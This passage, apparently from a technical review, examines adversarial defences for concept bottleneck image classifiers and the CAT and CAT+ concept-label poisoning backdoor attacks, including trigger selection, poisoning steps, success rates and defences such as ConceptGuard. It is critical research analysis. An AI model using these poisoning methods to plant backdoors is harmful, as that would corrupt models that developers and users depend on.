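If the concept vector of a correctly classified photograph were more than 17.7 from every class boundary, every possible concept vector would be on the same side of those boundaries, and the model would name the same species for every photograph. With 15 equally common species, it would be right about 7% of the time. The model with the reported length of 4,250 was right 61.6% of the time, so the concept vector of every photograph it classified correctly must be within 17.7 of a boundary.

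This limits how large the reported length can be. The reported length is the reciprocal of the average attackability, and a photograph within 17.7 of a boundary has an attackability of at least 1/17.7. Even if all the misclassified photographs were infinitely far from a boundary, the reported length could be at most 17.7 / 0.616, or about 29. The lengths in the last four rows of the table are all far above their limits.

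The recommended setting is doubtful too. If photographs of two different species are both classified correctly, a straight line between their concept vectors must cross the boundary between the species. Their distances from that boundary therefore can't add up to more than the distance between the vectors. If about a tenth of the 312 concepts are present in each bird, two birds differ in at most about 62 concepts, and their vectors are at most about 7.9 apart. Their distances from the boundary then average at most about 4, not 14.3.

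A move thousands of units long must end far outside the range of concept scores that a photograph could produce. Sridhar's formula for reaching a chosen class could generate such points. It requires the chosen class to beat all the others by the same amount, which can take an enormous change in the scores if f has nearly identical weights for several species. Sridhar doesn't specify which formula produced the table, so this explanation is a guess.

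The stability loss can itself push f towards such weights. Suppose training changed the toy model to

s = 0.002c1 + 0.002c2 - 0.001c3 + 0.5.

The weights now have a length of only 0.003, so a hawk with the scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) is about 168 from the boundary. The stability loss is very low, but only because the model ignores the concepts and always predicts "hawk". The loss is just as low for a misclassified photograph of a gull, because D² doesn't depend on which side of the boundary the photograph is on. Only the task loss discourages this solution, and its influence shrinks as ν grows. The falling accuracy in the table fits this pattern.

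### From concept space to pixels

An attacker changes pixels, so a wider margin in concept space helps only if it forces the attacker to change the image more. Sridhar argues that it does, starting from a correct lower bound on the pixel change, D / L, where L is the most that g can magnify a change in its input.

Sridhar then claims that a longer concept change needs a longer pixel change, and that the two pixel changes differ in length by at least the difference in length between the concept changes, divided by L. This doesn't follow, because subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound on the difference. If one house costs at least £100,000 and another at least £300,000, the first can still cost more.

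A concept predictor with two pixels and two concepts shows the failure:

g(x1, x2) = (x1, 0.01 × x2)

Here L is 1, and this g meets all of Sridhar's conditions. Raising the first concept by 0.5 takes a pixel change of 0.5, but raising the second by only 0.01 takes a pixel change of 1.

The valid bound is of little use without a value for L, which Sridhar doesn't report. L can also differ between the defended and undefended models, since training updates g as well.

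The only direct evidence from images comes from two photographs that Sridhar altered, the black-footed albatross with a perturbed tail and a sooty albatross with noise added to its breast (budget 0.4). The undefended model changed its answer for both, but a model trained with ν at about 0.083 didn't. Sridhar appears to have shown the same altered photograph to both models. If so, the attack on the black-footed albatross's tail may have used the undefended model's gradients, and an attack using SPECTRA's own gradients might have worked.

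### Why a wider margin doesn't protect the concepts

If SPECTRA widened the margins as claimed, it would help an attacker who wants to falsify the concepts and keep the class, because the concepts could change more before the class changed.

Suppose training widens the hawk's margin in the toy model by changing the constant from 1.6 to 0.6:

s = 2c1 + 2c2 - c3 - 0.6

In the original model, erasing the bill and adding a clear long tail gave the scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.9), so s was -0.5 and the class changed to "gull". The same scores now give s = 0.5, and the class is still "hawk". The attacker can therefore change the explanation more without changing the answer.

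In Sridhar's skin-lesion example, a wider margin might keep the diagnosis at "malignant", but an attack could still erase "irregular border" from the predicted concepts. Sridhar reports no erasure or introduction rates for the defended model.

### Tolerating wrong concepts

The robust neural probabilistic circuit of Chen and Zhao also protects the class, but it changes how the model uses its concept predictions, not how it learns them. As in the original circuit, g predicts attributes with several possible values, such as colour. The robust version prepares as follows:

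1. List the attribute combinations that are common in the training data, and assign each to its most likely class.
2. Find d, the smallest number of attributes in which combinations from two different classes differ.
3. Set the radius r to (d - 1) / 2, rounded down.
4. Give each class a neighbourhood, which consists of its listed combinations and all the unlisted ones that differ from them in at most r attributes.

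For an image x, the score for class y is

score(y) = Σ P(N_k | x) × Σ P(y | a)

where the first sum runs over all classes k, and N_k is the neighbourhood of class k. The second sum runs over the listed combinations a of class k. The concept predictor supplies P(N_k | x), and the circuit supplies P(y | a). Dividing the scores by their total turns them into probabilities.

For example, suppose there are only two kinds of sign. No-entry signs are red and round with a slash, and the others are blue and square with an arrow. They differ in three attributes, so r is 1. If g gives each no-entry attribute a probability of 0.95, the exact combination has a probability of 0.95³, or 0.86, and its neighbourhood has a probability of 0.99. If an attack then lowers the probability of "red" to 0.1, the exact combination falls to 0.09, but the neighbourhood still has 0.91 because it includes blue, round signs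 with a slash. The model still predicts "no entry".

### What the guarantee covers

Chen and Zhao prove that an attack can't shift the class probabilities by more than the largest relative change in any neighbourhood's probability, |1 - P(N_k | x′) / P(N_k | x)|. An attack that moves probability only within neighbourhoods doesn't change the class probabilities.

The limit can be too loose to be useful. In the example, the no-entry neighbourhood loses only 8% of its probability, but the other sign's neighbourhood rises from 0.007 to 0.088, a relative change of about 11. A shift in class probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the limit rules nothing out here, even though the model gives the right answer.

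A second theorem compares the robust circuit with the original. It assumes that g is randomised and differentially private, which here means that a perturbation within the budget can change the probability of each output only by a limited factor. The upper limit for the original circuit is then larger than the limit for the robust one by a factor of half the number of possible attribute combinations, which is 50,000 for five digits. Chen and Zhao show that both limits are exact in some cases. In other cases, a higher upper limit doesn't prove that the original circuit is less robust, so the experiments are better evidence.

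### Results and limits of the robust circuit

On unaltered images, the robust circuit was 99.4% to 99.95% accurate across the four datasets, slightly better than a standard concept bottleneck model on each. On images of three digits, where r is 1, it beat the best other model by up to 45 percentage points when an attack targeted one digit. With five digits and r = 2, it led by 37 points when the attack targeted two. Its lead tended to shrink once the number of targeted digits exceeded r.

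Chen and Zhao also varied r on the five-digit images. The intended value of 2 gave the best accuracy under attack. With r = 5, every neighbourhood contained every combination, so the image no longer affected the answer, and accuracy was 29.9% both with and without an attack. Robustness figures need accuracy figures next to them because a model can be unaffected by attacks and still be nearly useless.

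The method needs classes that differ in several attributes, and real classes often don't. In the original traffic-sign data, some signs differ in only one of the four attributes, so r is 0 and the method tolerates no errors. To raise d to 3, Chen and Zhao merged 29 sign types into four classes. One class contains every speed limit from 20 to 120, so the near-perfect accuracy on this dataset doesn't reflect how much detail was lost.

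They suggest raising d by repeating attributes in the list. That increases the count, but if the copies come from the same prediction, an attacker who falsifies one falsifies all of them. New attributes with independent visual evidence would help more but would require more labelling.

On the traffic signs, attacking one attribute also disturbed the others, probably because g had learned to use features of one to recognise another. For instance, training on white diamond-shaped signs can lead g to use the diamond shape to predict the colour. To weaken these links, Chen and Zhao trained g on both the original images and images in which they had attacked one randomly chosen attribute. The other attributes then lost much less accuracy, and both circuits beat the other concept-based models at every budget. But Chen and Zhao describe this training only for the circuits, so part of the lead may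 come from the training rather than the circuits.

The robust circuit leaves the explanation unprotected. In the digit and face experiments, accuracy on the targeted attribute fell to nearly 0% at the largest budgets. With a traffic sign, a user would see that the model labels the sign as blue but still correctly classifies it as "no entry". An erasure attacker wants the same outcome, a correct answer with a false explanation.

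### Training on broken rules

Another approach is to train on images that make the concepts and the class contradict each other. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, start with a rule such as "a red octagon is a stop sign". Their attack alters an image until the model detects red and an octagon but doesn't predict a stop sign. They then retrain the model on these images and the originals.

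The experiments used ordinary networks, not concept bottlenecks, and added small linear classifiers to read the concepts from the hidden layers. One small network, M3, had an F1 score of 0.11 on traffic signs altered by projected gradient descent. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Retraining on broken rules raised M3's score to 0.79, while ordinary adversarial training raised it to 0.94.

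A control experiment suggests that the broken rules weren't the main reason for the improvement. When Dankworth and colleagues retrained the same network on images altered to follow the rules more closely, it scored 0.85. On several other networks, breaking the rules worked better than following them. However, ordinary adversarial training still did best against this attack on all the traffic-sign networks.

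The rules were more useful against a misleading shortcut. Dankworth's team pasted a small coloured rectangle into the training images, and the rectangle gave away the class. A vision transformer trained on these images scored only 0.13 on the original test images. Ordinary adversarial training raised the score to 0.926, and retraining on broken rules raised it to 0.939. These scores don't measure whether an attacker can still falsify the concepts, so the method's value for a concept bottleneck is unknown.

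### Attacks designed against each defence

The three defences for concept-based models have different aims, so their success rates can't be ranked on one scale.

| Defence | What it tries to protect | Cost on unaltered images | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust concept learning | Concepts | CUB species error up from 19% to 28% | Erasure, introduction and confounding, with no reported adaptation |
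| SPECTRA | Class | CUB accuracy down from 72.2% to 70.2% at the recommended setting | A formula in concept space and two altered photographs |
| Robust circuit | Class, even if some concepts are wrong | Almost none on datasets with well-separated classes | Three kinds of image attack on the attributes |

Robust concept learning has the best evidence that training can protect the concepts, but existing methods could make its test harder. An attacker could start from several random points within the budget, try different weights for the concept and class terms, and add a gradient-free search. The attacker could also target the raw logits, which keep a useful slope when the 0-to-1 scores are nearly flat. If the erasure rate on the X-rays stayed near 1% under all these attacks, gradient masking would be an unlikely explanation for the low rate.

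SPECTRA lacks even the basic test, which would run projected gradient descent through the defended f and g on the whole test set, at several budgets, and count both changed classes and erased concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested smoothing in a similar way, passing the attack's gradients back through the classifier and the image generator.

The robust circuit faced stronger attacks, but they aimed to make the attributes wrong in any way, not to produce specific wrong values. Wrong digits that match no listed combination may not favour any rival class. An attacker who knows the list can pick one rival and push the digits towards its combination. On the five-digit images, any two listed combinations from different classes differ in all five digits, so changing three digits to the rival's values is enough to enter its neighbourhood. Chen and Zhao's three-digit attack doesn't aim for those values,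 so its results may understate what this attacker could achieve.

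## How do poisoned concept labels plant a backdoor?

An attacker who can edit the training data can teach the model a false rule and exploit it later. Lai and colleagues first posted a description of such an attack on concept bottleneck models in 2024 and published the full study in April 2026. They call the basic version CAT (Concept-level Backdoor ATtacks), and a variant, CAT+, chooses its trigger differently.

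### What the attacker changes

The attacker first fixes the trigger t, a value of 0 or 1 for each of the chosen concepts. Poisoning a training example then means making the change

(x, c, y) → (x, c ⊕ t, target class)

where c ⊕ t stands for the concept labels c with the trigger's values written over them. Concepts outside the trigger keep their labels, and the image x stays as it was.

In the main experiments, the attacker poisons only examples from classes other than the target, so each poisoned example has a false class label as well as false concept labels. This is called a dirty-label attack. The false class labels are essential to this attack because they train the model to assign a bird with the trigger to the target class, whatever its other concepts are. Lai and colleagues also define a clean-label attack, which poisons only examples of the target class and so leaves every class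 label correct.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an ordinary classifier just by falsifying class labels. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker picks a simple pixel feature that about 5% of the training images happen to have in one corner, and relabels those images as the target class. An earlier attack, *Clean-image Backdoor*, is closer to CAT. It targets models that assign several labels to each image, and its trigger is a combination of labels, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light in the same picture.

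### How CAT and CAT+ choose the trigger

CAT looks for concepts that reveal little about the target class:

1. Collect all the training examples of the target class and an equal number of random others.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the concept labels whether an example belongs to the target class.
3. Take the concepts with the smallest weights, ignoring the sign.
4. Set all of them to the value that is unusual in the dataset. If most concept labels are "absent", as on CUB, the trigger sets its concepts to "present".

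Step 3 is meant to hide the attack, since changing an unimportant concept should attract less attention. Step 4 is meant to make the trigger effective.

CAT+ gives a score to every pair of a concept and a value, and adds the best pair to the trigger until the trigger is large enough. Let p0 be the target's share of all training examples and p its share of the examples with that value. The score simplifies to

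Z = p(p - p0) / (p0(1 - p0)).

It is zero if the value gives no information about the target and rises as the value becomes more typical of the target. *Guarding the Gate* (2024), which proposes a defence called ConceptGuard, notes that the trigger can mix ones and zeros, unlike in CAT.

Suppose the toy dataset has two more concepts, "striped breast" and "white throat", and contains 20 hawks and 80 gulls. The attacker's target is "hawk", so p0 is 0.2.

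| Concept and value | Photographs with that value | Hawks among them | p | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked bill present | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| Red wing present | 24 | 18 | 0.75 | 2.58 |
| Long tail absent | 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| White throat present | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Striped breast present | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 |

For a two-concept trigger, CAT+ selects the hooked bill and the red wing, while CAT selects the white throat and the striped breast, whose regression weights would be close to zero. These selections are almost opposite, which matters when interpreting the two methods' success rates.

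The CAT+ pseudocode overwrites a concept in the whole dataset and then measures the target class's share, which can't change because the class labels stay the same. The score makes sense only if p is the target's share among examples that already have the concept value, as in the table. If so, overwriting one concept doesn't affect the scores of the others, so adding concept-value pairs one by one gives the same trigger as ranking them all once.

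Choosing a trigger is cheap. For 20 concepts on CUB, CAT took about 2 seconds on average and CAT+ about 29.

### A small poisoned dataset

The attacker now poisons two of the 100 photographs, an injection rate of 2%. The concept labels below are in the order red wing, hooked bill, long tail, striped breast, white throat.

| Photograph | Original labels | After CAT | After CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
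| Gull A, poisoned | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), gull | (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), hawk | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), hawk |
| Gull B, poisoned | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), gull | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), hawk | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1), hawk |
| Gull C | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), gull | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hawk D | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), hawk | unchanged | unchanged |

The CAT rows contain a rule that no clean dataset would support, that a bird with a striped breast and a white throat is a hawk. In the CAT+ rows, birds with a red wing and a hooked bill are hawks. This is usually true, but the rows falsely list those features for these two gulls.

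### How the trigger reaches the label predictor

Lai and colleagues train both parts of the model jointly, so f receives g(x) rather than the false concept labels, and x is still an ordinary photograph of a gull. Before f can learn to connect a striped breast and a white throat with "hawk", g has to give those concepts high scores for gulls A and B. Nothing in the two photographs supports those scores, and nothing distinguishes the photographs from those of other gulls, because the attacker picked them at random. The concept predictor would have to memorise each photograph. A large network can do that, although the random cropping and colour changes that Lai and colleagues apply during training make it harder.

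The attack on ordinary classifiers in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* avoids this difficulty because all the relabelled images share a feature that the network can detect in the pixels.

The training method should affect how strong the backdoor is. In the independent variant that Koh and colleagues tried, the label predictor f learns directly from the concept labels, so it would train on the poisoned rows exactly as the attacker wrote them. This would probably make the backdoor stronger, but Lai and colleagues describe only joint training.

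If f can't learn, the attacker can only corrupt g. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, tested models in which a fixed set of logical rules turns the concepts into an answer. Their attacker altered images and class labels but couldn't change the rules. On average, these models resisted backdoors better than ordinary networks with the same image encoder. However, the rules gave only limited protection against attackers who would accept any wrong answer. For example, if the answer is the sum of a known 7 and an unknown digit, misreading the digit can make the answer wrong but can't make it 3. A label predictor learned from data has no such fixed limits, and poisoned examples can change it along with g.

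As a side effect, the false class labels make the target class much more common in the training data, which could by itself push uncertain predictions towards it. Each species in CUB makes up about 0.5% of the photographs, so at an injection rate of 10%, the target species has about 20 false examples for every genuine one.

### Success rates on birds and other animals

An attack succeeds here if the poisoned model assigns a triggered example from another class to the target class. The main experiments target class 0. The trigger covers 20 of 116 concepts on CUB and 17 of 85 on Animals with Attributes. For comparison, Lai and colleagues also poisoned the data with randomly chosen trigger concepts.

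| Dataset | Injection rate | Accuracy without the trigger, CAT+ | Success, random | Success, CAT | Success, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | none | 80.70% | | | |
| | 2% | 80.26% | 0.36% | 24.36% | 77.65% |
| | 5% | 78.82% | 1.27% | 35.90% | 87.51% |
| | 10% | 75.53% | 5.78% | 59.28% | 93.01% |
| Animals with Attributes | none | 84.68% | | | |
| | 2% | 82.87% | 1.58% | 31.43% | 25.32% |
| | 5% | 80.62% | 2.76% | 50.03% | 45.37% |
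| | 10% | 76.99% | 8.96% | 64.80% | 65.32% |

On CUB, CAT+ performs far better than CAT, and at 2% it lowers accuracy by less than half a point. At 10% accuracy drops by about 5 points, which a developer with a clean model for comparison would probably notice. On the animal dataset, CAT+ is not clearly better than CAT.

Two other ways of choosing concepts gave mixed results on CUB at 10%. Choosing the concepts that vary most across the training set reached only 12.65%. Choosing those that most strongly affect the model's score for the target class, as measured by gradient size, reached 76.45%, with an accuracy of 73.90%.

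Larger triggers generally worked better on CUB, but the success rate did not rise steadily. At a 10% injection rate, CAT+ succeeded 26.65% of the time with two concepts, 63.72% with eight, 39.37% with 15 and 93.01% with 20. Larger triggers may work better partly because no single attribute can identify a species. Lai and colleagues kept only attributes that appear in at least 500 photographs, while each species has about 59 photographs. This does not explain the drop at 15 concepts, and random variation between training runs may be large. CAT succeeded 35.90% of the time in one experiment and 44.66% in another, though both used a 5% injection rate and the same trigger size.

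Replacing the ResNet-50 image network with a vision transformer, another widely used design, lowered the success rate of CAT+ by 21 points to 72.05%, with accuracy falling from 87.30% to 81.48%. This drop suggests that the choice of image network matters, although the attack worked on both and Lai and colleagues conclude that it works whatever image network is used.

According to the paper, the trigger can lower accuracy by at most the injection rate times the average loss on a triggered example. At an injection rate of 10%, accuracy could then never fall by more than 10 points. But if 93% of the triggered examples go to the wrong class, accuracy on them is at most 7%, a loss of almost 70 points. In the derivation, the symbol for the injection rate instead stands for the share of test examples with the trigger.

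### Results for 50 target species

The 93.01% figure is for one target species. Lai and colleagues also targeted every fourth species on CUB, 50 in all, with the same trigger size and an injection rate of 10%. The success rate of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% to 95.11%, with an average of 34% and a median of about 23%. It exceeded 90% for only two species, including class 0, and was below 10% for 13.

CAT averaged 31% over the same 50 species and beat CAT+ on 24 of them. The large advantage of CAT+ in the main results is therefore mostly specific to class 0. Accuracy without the trigger stayed between about 74% and 76% for every target, so the attack reduces it by about the same amount whether or not the backdoor works.

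Lai and colleagues suggest that similarity between classes and sparse concept labels explain the variation. An attacker who doesn't care which species the model predicts could pick one of the vulnerable ones, but one who needs a particular answer, such as "benign" for a skin lesion, can't count on a success rate near 93%.

### What the trigger would do without the poison

Lai and colleagues measured all these rates by writing the trigger's values directly into the concept vectors of normal test photographs, so the poisoned model never had to detect the trigger in an image.

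Users also write values into the concept vector when they correct the model. A bottleneck model that works properly should change its answer when someone marks a red wing and a hooked bill as present. For example, a gull with the scores (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) in the original, unpoisoned toy model has the sum s = 0.2 + 0.4 - 0.7 - 1.6 = -1.7, so the class is "gull". Writing in the CAT+ trigger gives (1, 1, 0.7) and s = 1.7, so the class becomes "hawk" and the attack succeeds even though the model has no backdoor.

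Applying the same trigger to the same model trained on clean data would show how much of an attack's success rate comes from the backdoor. Lai and colleagues don't report this control. Their table comparing selection methods lists the unattacked model's accuracy (80.70%) but has only a dash for its attack success rate.

The order of the methods gives reason to worry. The two most successful, CAT+ and gradient-based selection, both choose concepts that are already tied to the target class. If f simply learned whatever pattern the poisoned examples carried, a random pattern repeated in 10% of the training data should have worked fairly well too, but it reached only 5.78%. (Lai and colleagues don't specify which values the random trigger used.)

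The results at different injection rates allow a rough estimate of how often the trigger would work without poisoning. Both methods choose the trigger before poisoning any data, so a trigger of a given size should be about the same at every rate. For class 0 and 20 concepts, CAT succeeded 6.89% of the time at an injection rate of 1% and 59.28% at 10%. If more poison never makes the attack weaker, an unpoisoned model would classify at most about 7% of the triggered examples as the target class. Most of CAT's success on this species at the 10% rate therefore comes from the poisoning.

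We can infer much less about CAT+ from the same reasoning. It already succeeded 57.70% of the time at 1%, so the rate on a clean model could be anywhere from zero to about 58%. With 23 concepts, it started at 74.76% and rose only to 90.65%. The poisoning clearly has some effect for class 0, but the size of that effect is unknown.

Another control would change only the class labels of the poisoned examples, not their concept labels. If CAT+'s trigger worked almost as well on a model trained this way, the false concepts would have contributed little, and the extra examples with the target's label would explain most of the increase. The random trigger partly tests this, since it came with just as many false class labels, but its concepts weren't typical of the target.

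### From the trigger to an altered image

To use the backdoor in practice, the attacker needs a photograph that makes g output the trigger. Lai and colleagues call this problem Image2Trigger_c. Their solution is a generator, a U-Net (a network that turns one image into another), which adds a perturbation to a photograph. They trained it on the CUB training images with the loss

concept loss + α × image difference

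where the first term measures how far the poisoned model's concept predictions are from the trigger, and the second measures how much the photograph has changed. The weight α sets the balance between the two.

On the full CUB test set, the published paper reports an end-to-end success rate of 53.29%, compared with 93.01% when the trigger goes straight into the concept vector. The altered photographs had a structural similarity of 0.92 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, another measure of image quality, was 32.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 6 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. Because this is an average, some pixels can change much more, so it can't be compared directly with the customary limit of 8 levels for every pixel. Lai and colleagues describe the changes as largely imperceptible, although the caption to their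 sample images mentions limitations in image similarity.

It is unclear which attack produced the 53.29% figure. *CAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, reports the same figure for CAT, as a drop from 59.28%, and calls the experiment an initial demo. The published version attributes it to the strongest CAT+ setting. Either two experiments agreed to four digits, or one of the descriptions is wrong. If the figure belongs to CAT, the attack lost only 6 points instead of 40 when it went through the image.

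The earlier version also reports that the generator produced the trigger for 72.17% of the images. If CAT succeeded on 59.28% of those images and no others, the overall success rate would be about 43%, which is 10 points below the reported rate. The images on which the generator worked may have been easier to misclassify, or some perturbations may have reached the target class without the full trigger.

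Testing the second possibility requires another control, in which a clean model classifies the same altered photographs. A perturbation that makes g predict 20 features of a hawk may well make a clean model predict "hawk" too. Because the generator was trained on the poisoned model, its perturbations might not transfer to a different one, so a fair test would also train a new generator against the clean model. The published results include neither test. While the paper was under review, Lai and colleagues' project page listed the code as "coming soon", so other researchers could not easily run the tests.

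Training the generator requires access to the victim's g, or at least a close copy, whereas poisoning the labels requires no knowledge of the model. An attacker with that access could run projected gradient descent towards the target class on a clean model, without poisoning any labels. The backdoor is useful only if it allows smaller perturbations, works more often or lets the attacker use something simpler than a generator. A comparison with an ordinary targeted attack would show whether it does.

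An attacker could also wait for birds that naturally have the trigger. That might work for a trigger of two or three common concepts, but few birds would match a chosen pattern of 20 concepts unless they already looked like the target species.

### Who could change the labels

Lai and colleagues expect false labels to come in through crowd workers or public checklists. Outsourced labelling is a recognised weakness of ordinary classifiers too. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* names crowd-sourced annotation as one way malicious labels can enter the data, and Corallo and colleagues assume that a developer has outsourced data collection or labelling and that the attacker supplies data to that developer.

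The main experiments assume an attacker with more access than a single crowd worker has. The attacker must read the concept and class labels of the whole training set to choose the trigger, then change up to 20 concept labels and the species label in each poisoned example. Someone paid to answer questions about wing colours sees only a small part of the data and may be unable to change the species label. An employee of a labelling company, or anyone who can edit the finished dataset before the developer downloads it, fits these assumptions better. At an injection rate of 10%, such a person would overwrite at most 1.7% of the concept labels on CUB, but 10% of the class labels.

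A worker who can change only concept labels would have to use the clean-label version of the attack, which is limited to examples of the target class. On CUB, that limits the injection rate to about 0.5%, half the lowest rate that Lai and colleagues tested. It is unknown whether the attack would work at that rate.

If a developer copies concept labels from a table with one row per species, an attacker who edits the row for hawks changes the labels of every hawk and of no other bird. The model would then learn a false description of hawks, but anyone who knows birds could find the error by reading the table.

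How a developer cleans the labels also matters. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote, while Lai and colleagues kept the differences between individual birds. A vote taken after the poisoning might make the attack worse. At an injection rate of 2%, the target species already has four false examples for every genuine one, and all the false ones carry the trigger, so the vote would add the trigger to the labels of the genuine examples too.

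Accidental labelling errors make an attack somewhat harder to notice. Park, Mun and colleagues found that even moderate noise in the training labels lowers a concept bottleneck model's accuracy and makes its concepts less useful for explanation and correction. A small group of susceptible concepts accounted for most of the loss. A developer who sees accuracy fall by a few points may therefore blame careless labelling. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, experts had trouble identifying poisoned concept lists, and Neural Cleanse, a standard backdoor detector, flagged the wrong classes.

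### Do finer concepts make the attack easier?

CAT+ did better on CUB (93.01%) than on Animals with Attributes (65.32%), which Lai and colleagues credit to CUB's finer concepts. They argue that a long list of details such as "needle-shaped bill" contains many concepts that hardly matter for normal classification, so an attacker can use them without disrupting it. Changing a broad concept like "swims" affects many animals and lowers accuracy more. They conclude that more detailed explanations may give attackers more concepts to exploit.

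The idea is plausible for CAT, which selects unimportant concepts, but CAT's results contradict it, since the attack succeeded more often on the animals than on the birds at all three injection rates. The idea is less plausible for CAT+, which selects concepts tied to the target. The comparison also cites 312 concepts for CUB against 85 for the animals, although the attacked CUB model used 116.

Their additional experiments offer little support either. They tested several parts of LAD, a collection of 78,017 images with attribute labels. On fruit, with only 58 concepts, the success rate reached 97.22% with a trigger of eight concepts. On LAD's animals, with 123 concepts, the best rate for CAT+ was 79.67%. (The table for fruit is labelled as CAT, while the text credits its figures to CAT+.)

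These datasets differ in their classes, images and class frequencies, so no comparison between them isolates the effect of detail. On CUB alone, changing the target species moved the success rate by up to 95 points, much more than the 28-point gap the argument is meant to explain. A direct test would be to train models on the same photographs with 30, 60 and 116 concepts, keep the trigger at the same share of the concepts, and average over many target species.

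## Can poisoned concept labels be found or made harmless?

Lai and colleagues tested a detector for concept-level backdoors, which failed, and a defence, which greatly reduced the attack's success rate in most tests. They didn't test simple checks of the training labels, although their attack leaves conspicuous traces in them.

### Searching a trained model for its trigger

Neural Cleanse is a detector for ordinary image backdoors, in which the trigger might be a small white square in the corner of a photograph. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the idea that such a trigger is a shortcut. A tiny patch moves almost any image into the attacker's class, while moving every image into another class takes a much larger change. The method has four steps:

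1. Choose a class and search for a single patch that makes the model assign clean images to it. The patch has a pattern and a mask, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it with the pattern).
2. Make the patch as small as possible by minimising the classification loss plus λ times the sum of the mask values. The search adjusts λ so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.
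3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Compare the mask sizes. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

The target class had an index above 3 in all six models with image backdoors, while the clean versions of those models stayed below 2. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, the method flagged the target class but also wrongly flagged 23 others.

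Lai and colleagues ran this search on a bird model poisoned with CAT. The attack used a trigger of 20 concepts and an injection rate of 10%, and its target was class 0.

| Class | Mask size | Anomaly index | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target) | 25,233 | 1.04 | no |
| 2 | 25,490 | 2.51 | no, because the mask is unusually large |
| 16 | 24,659 | 2.24 | yes |
| 44 | 24,596 | 2.60 | yes |

A lower cut-off wouldn't have helped. The published values imply a median of about 25,050, so the mask for class 0 was slightly larger than usual, and the method flags only unusually small masks. The two flags also mean little, because the mask for class 44 is less than 2% below the median, and about five of 200 classes would fall below the cut-off by chance if mask sizes followed a bell curve. The search found no small patch for any class. A typical mask covered 38% of the photograph if the images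 were 256 pixels on each side, as in training.

The search probably had no patch to find. CAT leaves the training images unchanged, so no patch appeared alongside the false labels. To set off the backdoor, one fixed patch would have to make g output the right values for 20 concepts on nearly every photograph, whatever the bird looks like. Even when Lai and colleagues wrote those values directly into the concept vector, the backdoor worked on only 59% of the photographs, and the search requires 99%.

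A fairer test would search the concept layer. For each class, the defender would look for the smallest set of concepts that, when overwritten, makes the model assign most concept vectors to that class. This should take little compute because f is small. It could still miss CAT+, since overwriting concepts typical of the target can change the class even in a clean model. A CAT trigger should stand out more because it uses concepts with little connection to the target.

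Other detectors examine how the network responds to its training examples. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues group the network's internal responses to separate poisoned examples from genuine ones. Lai and colleagues report results only for Neural Cleanse, so their experiment shows that one image detector missed a kind of trigger it wasn't built to find.

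### Voting among models with different concepts

ConceptGuard, the defence in *Guarding the Gate*, comes from several of the same researchers. It doesn't try to find the trigger. It divides the concepts among several models, in the hope that the trigger will corrupt only a minority of them:

1. Convert each concept's name, such as "bill shape is dagger", into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
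2. Use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the concepts into m clusters with similar names.
3. For each cluster, train a separate bottleneck model on all the photographs and class labels, but with only that cluster's concepts.
4. Let each model vote for a class. The class with the most votes wins, and if there is a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

The table shows how often the attack moved examples from other classes to the target class. The injection rate was 5%, and the trigger had 20 concepts for the birds and 17 for the animals.

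| Clusters | CAT, birds | CAT, animals | CAT+, birds | CAT+, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.66% | 48.24% | 89.68% | 63.81% |
| 3 | 30.78% | 28.84% | 42.75% | 57.56% |
| 4 | 11.55% | 48.77% | 17.16% | 5.36% |
| 5 | 25.95% | 10.54% | 16.64% | 67.54% |
| 6 | 23.84% | 13.68% | 20.12% | 9.24% |
| 8 | 17.70% | 9.90% | 30.92% | 5.87% |
| 10 | 10.22% | 3.73% | 19.33% | 5.15% |

The main results use four clusters for the birds and six for the animals. Lai and colleagues present the same bird figures for three to six clusters as a prototype in their 2026 paper, so this is one experiment reported twice, not independent confirmation.

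The defence did not reduce accuracy on clean data, where four bird models voting together were 83.03% accurate, compared with 81.65% for a single model. Its main drawback is the extra computation, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of clusters.

However, the protection varies sharply with the number of clusters. On the animal dataset, the CAT+ attack succeeded 5.36% of the time with four clusters, 67.54% with five and 9.24% with six. With five clusters, the defended model did worse than the undefended one. The number of clusters affects how the trigger concepts are distributed, and some arrangements may give the attacker a majority of the votes. Chance differences between training runs could also contribute.

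The defence worked less well against stronger attacks on the bird dataset. At an injection rate of 10%, the defence with four clusters reduced the success rate of CAT+ from 92.40% to 34.21%, and that of CAT from 60.48% to 38.50%. At the same injection rate, the defence did not help against a CAT trigger of 23 concepts, which succeeded 47.02% of the time without it and 48.20% with it.

*Guarding the Gate* also reports results for 13 other target species, and the attack's success rate is lower with the defense in all 26 comparisons. But the undefended figures are doubtful. The table gives an injection rate of 5%, yet all 26 undefended accuracies are identical to the ones Lai and colleagues report for the same species at 10%. Nine of the 26 undefended success rates differ from theirs. Each of these is higher than their figure for the same species and identical to their figure for a nearby species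 in the list.

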